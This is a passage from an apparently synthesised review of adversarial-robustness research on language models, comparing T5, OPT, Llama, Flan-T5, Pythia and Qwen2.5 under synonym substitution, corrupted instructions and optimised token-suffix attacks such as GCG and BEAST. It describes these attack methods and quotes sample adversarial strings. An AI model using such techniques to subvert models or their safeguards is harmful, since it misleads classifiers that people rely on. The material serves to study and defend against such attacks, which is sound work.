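| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
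| OPT | 350 million | 19.2% | 14.4% | 29.4% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 16.8% | 11.0% | 23.5% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 16.4% | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.6% |

Size helped most clearly with T5 on DBpedia, where the ASR fell with each increase in model size, from 59.5% to 11.1%. Better task performance cannot explain this, because even the smallest T5 classified 98.2% of the clean inputs correctly. T5's ASR fell just as steadily on AGNews, from 58.1% to the corrected 8.1%.

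OPT's gains were smaller. On IMDB, its ASR fell from 23.0% to 15.0% as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. Yang and colleagues write that the ASR on the two topic tasks drops markedly at around 770 million to 1 billion parameters in both families. This is true of T5 on DBpedia, but OPT's ASR barely changed on either task between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, rising slightly on AGNews.

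Increasing T5's size did not make it more robust on SST-2. Its ASR rose from 73.0% for the smallest model to 94.0% at 770 million parameters, then fell to 76.7% for the largest. The smallest model also had higher robust accuracy than the largest (24.2% compared with 22.5%), although it was almost six points less accurate on clean sentences. T5 also did badly on MRPC at every size, with an ASR of 95.9% for the smallest model, 77.7% at 770 million parameters and 92.0% for the largest.

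OPT's ASR on SST-2 fell steadily up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 13-billion model had the highest ASR in the family. The eight-point jump is too large to be due to the choice of sentences if Yang and colleagues attacked all 1,820 in the test set. It could come from one unlucky fine-tuning run, although the model's clean accuracy of 96.6% looks normal. Size had no consistent effect on Llama. The larger model had a lower ASR on two tasks and a higher one on three, and the two models never differed by more than four points.

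Yang and colleagues suggest that T5's results on SST-2 and MRPC fluctuate because the attack can use a larger model's gradients to find influential words more precisely. The attack would then strengthen as the model grows, which could cancel some of the benefit of size.

The replacement rates on SST-2 suggest that the largest T5 was harder to fool than its ASR implies. The attack replaced 14.3% of the words for the smallest T5 and 20.4% for the largest, or about three and four words in an average sentence. Meng and colleagues treat a higher replacement rate as a sign of robustness because the attacker had to change more. That interpretation is probably right here, since the two models have similar ASRs.

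Size may help most on topic tasks because such texts usually contain many clues to the label. An article about a football match might name the teams, the stadium and the score, and a larger model may be better at using the clues the attack leaves intact. The label of a single sentence from a film review may depend on only one or two words. Nobody tested this explanation directly, but the IMDB results fit it reasonably well, since the reviews are long and T5's ASR on them fell from 84.9% to 64.4% between 60 million and 3 billion parameters.

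### Are autoregressive models more robust?

Yang and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models withstand synonym substitution better than encoder-decoder models. The evidence looks strong on three of the five tasks, where every OPT and Llama model had a lower ASR than every T5 model, including T5 models almost 90 times the size of the smallest OPT. On SST-2, the highest autoregressive ASR was 18.5% and T5's lowest was 73.0%. On MRPC, the figures were 24.7% and 77.7%.

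On the two topic tasks, the claim holds only for the smaller models. The next table compares the largest model of each family and shows in brackets the average share of words that the attack replaced.

| Task | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 13 billion | Llama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 47.5% or 66.0% (13.3%) | 15.0% (6.7%) | 13.0% (8.8%) |
| SST-2 | 76.7% (20.4%) | 18.5% (7.2%) | 15.7% (8.8%) |
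| MRPC | 92.0% (8.7%) | 11.6% (5.6%) | 11.9% (7.4%) |
| AGNews | 8.1% (18.7%) | 18.1% (9.4%) | 17.7% (8.4%) |
| DBpedia | 11.1% (17.2%) | 20.2% (5.8%) | 26.6% (9.1%) |

T5 had the lowest ASR on AGNews and DBpedia, and even its uncorrected figure of 15.3% would have been the lowest on AGNews. On DBpedia, T5 with 3 billion parameters already had a lower ASR than every OPT and Llama model. The encoder-decoder design therefore does not in general make a model vulnerable to synonym substitution.

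#### Unequal changes to the text

The attack replaced a larger share of the words for T5 than for OPT or Llama on all five tasks. Yang and colleagues cite T5's high replacement rate, alongside its high ASR, as evidence that T5 is less robust. But they define the rate as the amount of alteration needed to change a model's answer, so a high rate should indicate greater robustness. Meng and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, interpret the rate that way.

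The replacement rate is hard to interpret on its own because it probably covers only successful attacks. When Meng and Wattenhofer trained models on attacked texts, the replacement rate rose and then fell, while the attack's success rate kept falling. They suggest that the models first learned to resist the most heavily altered texts, so the attacks that still succeeded needed few replacements. OPT's replacement rates may be low for a similar reason, if the attack fooled OPT only when one or two replacements were enough but also fooled T5 on texts that needed more.

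In either case, the models' ASRs come from texts altered by different amounts. Limiting the attack to 7% of the words would probably lower T5's ASR on SST-2, but the size of the drop cannot be calculated from the published averages. T5's more heavily altered texts are also less likely to have kept their correct labels. Both problems could exaggerate T5's weakness on IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC, but they cannot explain its lead on AGNews and DBpedia, where it had the lowest ASR even though the attack replaced about twice as many words in its texts.

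#### Differences in pretraining

The three families also learned from different text and in different ways:

- T5 learned to fill gaps in text, with 15% of the tokens hidden. Its training also included labelled tasks from GLUE and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025).
- OPT learned to predict the next token in a varied collection of text.
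- Llama also learned to predict the next token, from trillions of tokens of publicly available text.

GLUE includes SST-2 and MRPC, so T5 had probably trained on these tasks before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it. The largest T5 also had its highest ASRs on these two tasks, and it did best on AGNews and DBpedia, which are not part of GLUE. Perhaps the earlier training led T5 to rely on a few telling words, which a gradient-guided attack then found easily. This is speculative, but it would explain why T5 is weak only on certain tasks, which its architecture alone would not explain.

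OPT and Llama were trained on different text, but at about 7 billion parameters their ASRs differed by less than five points on every task. The choice of text is therefore unlikely to explain T5's much higher ASRs, which could still come from its pretraining task, its labelled data or its architecture. Wang, Roberts and colleagues held the training text constant and found that changing the pretraining task alone can greatly alter an encoder-decoder's accuracy on new prompts.

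Fine-tuning can also change the ASR by tens of points without changing the architecture. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on inputs with some words swapped for similar ones, TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AGNews, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

Results from other synonym attacks do not support a general advantage for autoregressive models. Turbal and colleagues found GPT-2 about as vulnerable as BERT and RoBERTa, with average ASRs of 40–50%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OPT models of similar size had ASRs of 14–29%. The tasks and the amount of training data differed too, but the gap may mean that Yang and colleagues' attack works poorly on autoregressive models. Running a second attack on the same fine-tuned models would help test this.

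### Flan-T5 against T5

Flan-T5's instruction tuning covered more than a thousand tasks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 and ordinary T5 on IMDB and attacked both in the same way.

| Parameters | T5 clean accuracy | Flan-T5 clean accuracy | T5 ASR | Flan-T5 ASR | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.8% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 89.7% | +4.8 |
| 220 million | 80.1% | 87.8% | 94.6% | 88.6% | −6.0 |
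| 770 million | 90.5% | 91.4% | 83.1% | 87.3% | +4.2 |
| 3 billion | 91.5% | 92.3% | 64.4% | 74.9% | +10.5 |
| 11 billion | 93.5% | 91.2% | 47.5% | 66.0% | +18.5 |

Flan-T5 had a higher ASR than T5 at four of the five sizes. The exception, at 220 million parameters, may be due more to a problem with T5 than to instruction tuning. T5 was less accurate on clean reviews at this size than at 60 million parameters, which suggests that its fine-tuning went badly.

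The increase in ASR at 11 billion parameters is the largest but also the least certain, because the names of the two models may be swapped in the table. If they are, instruction tuning lowered the ASR by 18.5 points at that size, and Flan-T5 did worse at only three of the five sizes. The evidence that instruction tuning reduces robustness therefore comes mainly from the models with 60 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, where the ASR rose by 4 to 11 points and clean accuracy changed by less than one point.

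These three comparisons come close to the test that the ANLI studies of FLAN and T0 lacked, because the instruction-tuned and untuned models performed about equally well on the ordinary task. Both versions had learned the task through fine-tuning, so Flan-T5 did not benefit from understanding instructions better. In zero-shot use, that benefit might outweigh a somewhat higher ASR.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 is easier to attack because its tuning included datasets similar to IMDB. It may have learned the task more deeply, which would make it easier for an attacker to identify the words that influence its predictions. But ordinary T5 had probably trained on film-review sentences too, as part of GLUE. If Yang and colleagues are right, the effect should also be smaller on tasks unlike those in Flan-T5's tuning data, but they tested only IMDB.

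Another possible explanation is that any additional training can make a model easier to fool, with or without instructions, as it usually did in Turbal and colleagues' study. Tuning T5 on Flan-T5's tasks without the instructions, as Wei and colleagues did with FLAN in one experiment, would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of additional training.

Google may also have tuned Flan-T5 from a revised version of T5, in which case the two models differ in more than their tuning. *Transformer models* (2023) gives the three smallest versions of Flan-T5 as 80, 250 and 780 million parameters, compared with 60, 220 and 770 million for T5. The evidence is mixed, however, because *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* lists two of the Flan-T5 models at 220 and 770 million, the same sizes as T5.

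Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow's *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports a very different result for Flan-T5. Both Flan-T5 and RoBERTa had an ASR of 0% under TextFooler and another word-replacement attack. The RoBERTa result is hard to believe, because TextFooler reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 to 7.8% in Wang and Lin's tests. The BERT model in Gidatkar and colleagues' study also answered only 48% of the clean texts correctly, which suggests a problem with the set-up. Their study is therefore weak evidence against Yang and colleagues' finding.

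### Precision and LoRA

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with LoRA and at a numerical precision of 8 bits per weight to save memory. They checked on IMDB whether either choice affected robustness.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.2% |

Precision and LoRA each made almost no difference to the attack success rate (ASR). For T5 with 770 million parameters, the ASR was 83.1% with LoRA and 83.5% without it. For OPT, it was 18.6% with LoRA and 18.5% without it at 1.3 billion parameters, and 16.8% and 16.5% at 2.7 billion.

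The models trained with and without LoRA came from separate runs, yet their ASRs differed by less than half a point. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the 10.5-point increase for Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, although the weak T5 with 220 million parameters shows that a single run can go wrong. The small difference also makes LoRA a less likely reason for the high ASRs of the largest models in Turbal and colleagues' study, at least if the IMDB result carries over to their tasks.

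### A classification head

In the main results, OPT generates its label as a word. Yang and colleagues also tested it on IMDB with a classification head, a small added layer that some studies use to predict the label instead.

| Parameters | ASR when OPT writes the label | ASR with a classification head |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| 350 million | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 18.2% |
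| 2.7 billion | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| 13 billion | 15.0% | 16.4% |

The head raised the two smallest models' accuracy on clean reviews by 4.6 and 5.9 points, but it also raised their ASR by more than eight points, so their robust accuracy fell by about three to four points. The larger models' ASR changed by less than 1.5 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepFool finds the best direction of attack more easily when a model has a classification head. The original attack was designed for models of this kind, in which one part encodes the text and a final layer classifies it. If they are right, a head does not necessarily make a model less robust to other attacks, and the main results may slightly understate how vulnerable OPT is. The effect is too small to explain the gap between OPT and T5 on IMDB, where even with a head the most vulnerable OPT model had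 an ASR of 31.5%, compared with at least 47.5% for every T5.

The output layer also affects how much model size appears to improve robustness. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, the attack success rate fell by about a third when the models generated the label as text and by almost half when they had a classification head.

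## Corrupted and reworded instructions

The tests so far put the adversarial text in the item that a model had to judge, such as a review or a pair of sentences. An attacker can also leave the item clean and alter the instruction. Altering the instruction tests instruction tuning more directly, because this tuning teaches a model to connect an instruction's wording with the right task. A model fine-tuned only on film reviews hardly needs an instruction because it always does the same task, while a model used zero-shot relies almost entirely on the instruction to identify the task. As on ANLI, though, a model without instruction tuning may be unable to do the task even with a clean prompt.

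### Seven ways to alter an instruction

Zhu and colleagues built the benchmark PromptRobust, earlier called PromptBench, to measure the effect of altered instructions. They treat an input as an instruction P followed by an item x, whose correct answer is y. The attack looks for a single change δ to the instruction that makes the model's total error on a dataset D as large as possible:

max over δ in C of Σ L(f(P + δ, x), y), summed over all (x, y) in D.

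Here f is the model, L measures its error on one item, and C is the set of permitted changes. The attack is adaptive for most models. Altering one instruction takes about 100 passes through the data on average, so Zhu and colleagues used at most 1,000 items from each of 13 datasets. The datasets cover tasks including sentiment analysis, inference, translation and mathematics.

The table shows how seven methods changed one instruction for mathematics problems, "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives the average relative performance loss across all models and datasets.

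| Level | Method | Change to the instruction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| Characters | DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| Words | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 31% |
| Words | BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" | 33% |
| Sentences | CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| Sentences | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 11% |
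| Meaning | Translation from another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

Word changes lowered performance the most, but they are also the most likely to make an instruction invalid. "Calculate the sum" is the wrong instruction for most mathematics problems, and "calculate the address" makes no sense. A bad substitution in an instruction affects every item in the dataset, whereas a bad synonym in a review affects only that review.

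Five people compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and judged at least 85% acceptable. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing. They were fairly lenient, accepting "Resolve the following mathematical answer" as a version of an instruction to resolve a question. When Zhu and colleagues left out the rejected instructions, the average loss from word changes fell only slightly, to 29% for TextFooler and 31% for BertAttack.

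### The performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues measure these losses with the performance drop rate (PDR):

PDR = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the clean instruction).

The score is the number of correct answers for classification, BLEU for translation, and F1 for reading comprehension. For classification, the PDR is therefore the same as the relative performance drop defined earlier.

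One test of GPT-4 used the 121 MNLI items from AdvGLUE. The model answered 77 correctly with a clean instruction and 33 after BertAttack altered the instruction, so the PDR is 1 − 33/77, or 57%. The items were also adversarial, but the calculation is the same for clean items.

A high PDR can reflect unusable answers rather than misjudged items. On AdvGLUE's 148 film-review sentences, BertAttack lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable labels. Zhu and colleagues report that altered instructions can lead models to reply with phrases such as "None of the above choices", which count as wrong regardless of how the model judged the review.

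### A small model with a small drop

Zhu and colleagues began with nine models and dropped three that did badly even with clean instructions. Two of these, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT, had no instruction tuning and scored 0% on QQP. All six remaining models had some form of instruction tuning, so the main results cannot show whether tuning helps.

Vicuna and Llama 2 have scores for only nine of the datasets. The table shows each model's average PDR over those nine and its clean accuracy on two of them.

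| Model | Parameters | Average PDR | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 13% | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 5% | 95.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 chat | 13 billion | 51% | 90.3% | 23.2% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 69% | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| ChatGPT | Not disclosed | 17% | 92.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 8% | 96.1% | 78.2% |

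Flan-T5-large performed about as well as ChatGPT, and its performance fell far less than that of Llama 2 and Vicuna, which have about 16 times as many parameters. Across these six models, size does not determine how well a model handles altered instructions.

The two Flan models may have done well because of their tuning data rather than their encoder-decoder architecture. Eight of the nine datasets come from GLUE, and the Flan tuning data include inference and paraphrase tasks of the same kinds. A model trained on many examples of a task may be able to identify it from the input alone, and so perform it despite a garbled instruction. Flan-T5 was less robust than ordinary T5 when Yang and colleagues altered film reviews, so its resistance to altered instructions does not extend to every kind of adversarial text.

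Vicuna's and Llama 2's high performance drop rates (PDRs) partly reflect their trouble with the clean instructions. Vicuna's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 21.1%, far below chance, which suggests that it often gave no usable label. Llama 2's PDR was 24–38% on SST-2, CoLA and MNLI, where its clean accuracy was above 50%, and 51–84% on the five two-label tasks where its clean accuracy was below 50%.

A low starting score can also make a modest loss look large. Vicuna's average PDR on SST-2 was 83%, but its clean accuracy was only 21.1%, so the loss would be about 18 percentage points. Llama 2's PDR of 24%, from a clean accuracy of 90.3%, would be a loss of about 22 points. These figures are rough because Zhu and colleagues attacked each model's best instructions, which would have started from a higher accuracy.

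GPT-4's PDR of 8% does not show that it is more robust than Flan-T5-large, whose 13% comes from attacks aimed at it. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions that had fooled ChatGPT. Such instructions did little harm to other models in a separate transfer test, where those that most damaged ChatGPT's performance lowered Flan-T5-large's by about 3% and Flan-UL2's by about 2%, on average over the seven methods.

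Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average PDR from 33–34% (zero-shot) to 21%. Solved examples had similarly made FLAN less dependent on the choice of template.

### Llama 2 at three sizes, with and without chat tuning

Zhu and colleagues made two more controlled comparisons within the Llama 2 family. The first covered the chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had the same kind of fine-tuning. On SST-2 and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, larger models were usually more accurate with clean instructions. Under attack, a smaller model sometimes beat a larger one. Zhu and colleagues say in the main text that larger models are typically more robust, but their detailed discussion describes this advantage only for clean instructions.

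The second compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after chat tuning. The chat version was consistently more accurate under attack, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning could serve as a defence.

This pair is better evidence about tuning than the comparison of six unrelated models, because both versions have the same architecture, size and pretraining. But it is only one pair, tested on at most two tasks (SST-2 and CoLA according to the text, but only SST-2 according to the results caption). Both tasks have two labels, and an effect on them might not appear in translation or mathematics.

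Testing many items does not solve this problem, because a single unlucky wording may cause 1,000 wrong answers. The effect of an attack varied widely between wordings and methods. For Llama 2 chat with 13 billion parameters, the PDR on SST-2 averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

The comparison also uses accuracy under attack, so the chat version may lead only because it performs better with the clean instruction. Like ChatGPT, the chat version was trained on human preferences as well as instruction-tuned, so its lead cannot be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

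### Valid instructions in new words

Models can also fail when an instruction is correct and clearly written but worded differently from those in their tuning data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and for 14 datasets from BIG-bench Lite, another large benchmark. The students wrote 319 instructions.

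Sun and colleagues compared these new instructions with ones from each model's tuning data. They tested Flan-T5, T0++ (an extended version of T0), and Alpaca (a Llama model tuned on about 52,000 instructions).

| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Loss in points | Loss on MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
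| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 | Gain of 0.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 | 0.9 |

Every model did worse overall with the new wording, by 3.8 points on average. The paper's text gives larger losses, including an average of more than five points and 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5, but its table lists that model's loss as 2.2 points.

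Much of the loss comes from a few datasets. The overall score averages four groups of tasks. One group has only two datasets, and the smaller Alpaca fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on one of them, a fact-checking task, and improved slightly on the other. T0++ lost most of its points on one dataset, Winowhy, where it fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. On MMLU, the new instructions made little difference to most models. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the students' instructions for MMLU were close to the familiar ones, and the models' internal representations of the two sets of instructions were indeed more similar on MMLU.

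New wordings also made performance less predictable. On a task about describing computer code, the largest Flan-T5 averaged 83.6% with familiar instructions, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across wordings. With new instructions, the average fell to 72.9% and the standard deviation rose to 22.2 points. Some of the students' instructions evidently worked well and others very badly.

#### The effect of size

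Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 at five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and found no sign that larger models closed the gap. Their detailed results for the eight question-answering datasets in BIG-bench Lite show how stable it was. The smallest model did slightly better with the new wording, but it was too weak overall for this to mean much. For the other four, the averages of those results are:

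| Flan-T5 parameters | Familiar wording | New wording | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 41.9% | 39.9% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 780 million | 51.7% | 49.1% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 3 billion | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 11 billion | 65.7% | 62.6% | 3.2 | 5% |

Larger models were much more accurate with either wording of the instructions, but they lost the same share of their accuracy as smaller models when the wording changed. Sun and colleagues note that models above 175 billion parameters might behave differently.

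*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3 models on MS MARCO, a search task, with ten paraphrases of one instruction. Before any training on the task, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 for ranking quality, depending on the paraphrase. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher on average and varied noticeably less. This differs from Sun and colleagues' result, but both can be right because this study measures the spread between paraphrases, while their table measures the average drop in performance when the wording is unfamiliar. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by several points, even for the largest models it tested.

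#### Wrong but familiar instructions

An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that Flan-T5 relies heavily on familiar wording. They gave the largest version six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, for the most similar task | 60.5% |
| Familiar, for a different task with the same answer format | 57.4% |
| New and correct, by the students | 56.8% |
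| New and correct, by the task's designer | 56.4% |
| Familiar, but telling the model not to do the task | 30.0% |
| Irrelevant text | 39.3% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the model performed better with wrong but familiar instructions than with correct but new ones. But the lead over the students' instructions is only 0.6 points and appears on just four of the seven datasets. More strikingly, an instruction for the wrong task lowered performance by only three points. The model must have worked out much of the task from the item and the answer options. Adding a negation halved its accuracy, however, so it did not simply ignore the instruction.

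### Training for consistent answers

Sun and colleagues propose a way to make a tuned model less sensitive to wording. They add a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input and leave the model's own weights unchanged. GPT-4 supplies paraphrases of existing instructions. Training then adjusts the vectors to minimise

ordinary prediction error + 0.8 × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities for a paraphrase differ from those for the original instruction, and is zero when the two are identical. The method therefore rewards the model for answering correctly and for giving the same answer to both wordings.

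On the BIG-bench tasks, this raised accuracy with new instructions from 42.9% to 46.6% for the smaller Alpaca and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. Alpaca's loss from new wording shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3. Accuracy with familiar instructions barely changed. The gains are modest, but simply training all of each model's weights on the paraphrases made both models worse, lowering Flan-T5's accuracy with new instructions by more than nine points.

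Later work has tried other remedies. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) corrupts the instructions during tuning, for example by shuffling or inserting words, so that the model learns to cope with them. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) tests remedies on models that are already instruction-tuned, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. Altered instructions lowered their performance by about 13% on average, as measured by the PDR. Having a model repeatedly clean up the instruction before answering worked best among the remedies it compares.

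### Base and tuned models since 2025

The advantage that Zhu and colleagues found for Llama 2's chat version does not hold in general. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They tuned each of five base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three instruction datasets. By measuring the effect of their own tuning before any preference training, they avoided the main confounding factor in the Llama 2 comparison.

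In tests that changed the spelling, wording or format of prompts but not what they asked for, models with conventional instruction tuning were often more sensitive than the base models they came from. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive whichever of the three datasets it was tuned on.

Conventional instruction tuning trains a model to predict the words of the response but not those of the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight given to each part and found that giving the response less weight consistently reduced sensitivity. The conventional setting produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the harm may therefore come from the conventional way of instruction tuning, which developers could change.

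The study's measure, POSIX, is based on how much the probability of a given response changes when one version of a prompt replaces another. It measures sensitivity rather than accuracy, so a tuned model could become more sensitive and still give the right answer every time. The results therefore do not directly contradict the finding that Llama 2's chat version is more accurate under attack, but they do undermine the idea that instruction tuning makes models insensitive to wording.

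Two other studies compare base and tuned models with noise in the test items instead of the instructions, and their results conflict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added realistic typing errors to tasks in 12 languages. They tested nine base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families alongside their tuned versions. Tuning improved scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to typos, and it may have made them more fragile. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found tuned models more resilient than base models when they added typos to multiple-choice questions or changed the answer options.

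Differences in tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues included mathematics and translation, where a model has to write out an answer, and typos hurt performance far more in mathematics than in inference. Kodavali and Singh compared base and tuned models mainly on questions with a fixed set of options. Both studies used versions tuned by the developers, whose training often goes beyond instruction tuning, so they isolate the effect of instruction tuning less well than Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment does.

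## Pythia and Qwen2.5 under optimised attacks

Chatterjee and colleagues could isolate the effect of instruction tuning because they tuned the base models themselves. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models of different sizes that were trained in the same way. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They also tested whether adversarial training works better on larger models, and measured how much computing power attackers and defenders need.

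### Two families of models

Pythia consists of ten autoregressive models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters as released. They have similar architectures and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens by the same procedure. Apart from size, they differ mainly through chance factors, such as the random numbers used in training.

Qwen2.5 is newer than Pythia and much better at ordinary tasks, but it isolates the effect of size less well. Its developers have not released the training data. Based on what is known about an earlier version, Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. If so, the smallest model had about 70% more training text, which could hide some of the effect of size. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the study also has only 28 times as many parameters as the smallest,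 compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia.

Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The classification layer is smaller, which reduces the Pythia models to between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. For most results, they repeated the fine-tuning at least three times with different random seeds and took the median attack success rate (ASR).

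### Six tasks and a few added tokens

The table gives the lowest clean accuracy for each of the smallest and largest Pythia models. The last column shows how many optimisation steps the main attack used in the size comparison.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
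| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

All the attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The simplest adds ten random tokens and keeps trying new ones until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. The other two, GCG and BEAST, optimise the added tokens against the model under test. GCG is the stronger of the two and produced the main results. In one example, it added a string beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" to an office email about a failed download. A human reader would still not call the email spam.

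Howe and colleagues count only inputs that a model classifies correctly before the attack, so the nine-point gap in clean accuracy on IMDB does not make the smallest Pythia model look less robust.

This rule works less well on Helpful and Harmless, where the models barely beat guessing. If a model with 60.9% accuracy on Helpful judged some pairs correctly and guessed on the rest, it would judge only about 22% of all pairs and guess another 39% correctly, so nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be guesses. An attack can presumably overturn a lucky guess more easily than a confident answer.

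This kind of attack almost always leaves the correct label unchanged. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the second password or word, so the added tokens cannot change the answer. On the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. The label is most doubtful on Harmless because the added text comes right after an assistant's reply. In one published example, the added text includes "They say you're too moronic". A reader who took this as part of the reply could reasonably judge that assistant less harmless.

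Howe and colleagues used ten steps of GCG on three tasks and two steps on the other three, to keep the attack success rates away from 0% and 100%. The results can therefore show how size affects robustness within a task, but not which task is easiest to attack.

### Size without adversarial training

Size improved robustness most on IMDB. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all the reviews it had classified correctly, but the largest on less than 20%. Given the clean accuracies, robust accuracy was near zero for the smallest model and at least 76% for the largest. OPT's ASR on IMDB fell much less with size in Yang and colleagues' study, but their smallest model was 16 times the size of the smallest Pythia classifier and they used a different attack.

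On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Differences in skill probably don't explain this, since even the smallest model was 98% accurate on clean emails. In earlier experiments, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia models above 100 million parameters were markedly more robust on Spam than smaller ones, but that robustness then seemed to level off until about 1 billion.

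On WordLength, larger models were no more robust to the attacks, even though the largest model was over eight points more accurate than the smallest on clean inputs.

Larger Pythia models were more robust on average across the six tasks. The other two attacks gave a similar but weaker pattern.

Qwen2.5 became more robust with size on Harmless but not on Spam, under both GCG and BEAST. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training text. Learning from such text may have made even the small Qwen2.5 models about as robust as the large ones on an easy task like Spam, but not on a hard one like Harmless. They did not test this explanation. In a separate test of safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack.

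### The role of chance

Two Pythia models of the same size can differ considerably in robustness. Each size had only one pretraining run, so Howe and colleagues could not compare separately pretrained copies. In the 2024 experiments, they took several saved versions of each model from the last 3% of pretraining and fine-tuned each one. These versions had learned from almost the same text, yet their ASRs varied widely. They found that the choice of saved version or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

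They suggest that training can produce many different sets of weights that work equally well on clean data, that only some of these hold up under attack, and that model size has little influence on which kind training produces. The smallest models varied less, but perhaps only because the attack succeeded against them almost every time.

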